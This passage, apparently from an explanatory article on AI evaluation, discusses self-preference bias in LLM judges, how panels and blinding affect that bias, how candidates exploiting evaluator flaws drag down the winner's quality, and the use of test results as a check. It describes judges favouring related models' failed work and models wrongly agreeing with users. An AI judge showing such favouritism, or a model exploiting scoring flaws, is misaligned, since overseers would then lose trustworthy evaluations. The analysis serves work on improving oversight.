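A single judge would pass a related model's failed work twice as often as an unrelated model's. On a panel of five with one related judge, the other four usually outvote it. With two related judges, the panel makes fewer mistakes than a single judge, but its favouritism is proportionally stronger. Pombal and colleagues found that using better judges reduced the bias more than using judges from more diverse families. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced it.

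In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward their own answers. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the researchers removed the grading criteria. This suggests that the judges respond to something in the answers themselves, such as a familiar style. Model families also differ in quality, so a judge's high ratings for models from its own family may be justified. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality.

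### Separate evaluators and verifiable outcomes

A second evaluator helps most when the two have different weaknesses and either can block a candidate. In the earlier example with rare but huge errors, suppose two evaluators each have a scoring flaw that 1% of candidates exploit, independently of the other flaw. With 100 candidates, averaging the two scores lowers the winner's average quality from 0.92 with one evaluator to 0.34, because a candidate can now win by exploiting either flaw. If the evaluators instead use the lower of the two scores, a candidate must exploit both flaws to benefit, and the winner's average quality rises to 2.48, almost as high as with perfect scoring.

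Using the lower of the two scores works only because the evaluators' flaws are independent and always raise a score. An evaluator that sometimes rates good candidates far too low would wrongly block them. If both evaluators learned the same preference from the same raters, the lower score would reflect that preference too. OpenAI's expert testers had a separate view that could have helped, but their doubts did not block the release.

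Varying the criteria can also help, because some criteria may reward agreement more than others. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, most of the models trained to favour the opposites of supportiveness and similar values wrongly agreed less often than models trained on neutral criteria, but the average improvement was only about one percentage point. Precise criteria do not guarantee correct evaluations either. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study passed work that had failed objective requirements.

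For such requirements, running the check is better than asking another model whether the work would pass. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, a post on the blog elmerdata, describes a 2026 paper by Yang Shu that added test suite results to the votes of AI judges. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases where the judges were divided and did not change on the rest. Yet the effective number of votes fell slightly, by 0.04, so someone who used that number to decide whether to add the tests would have left them out.
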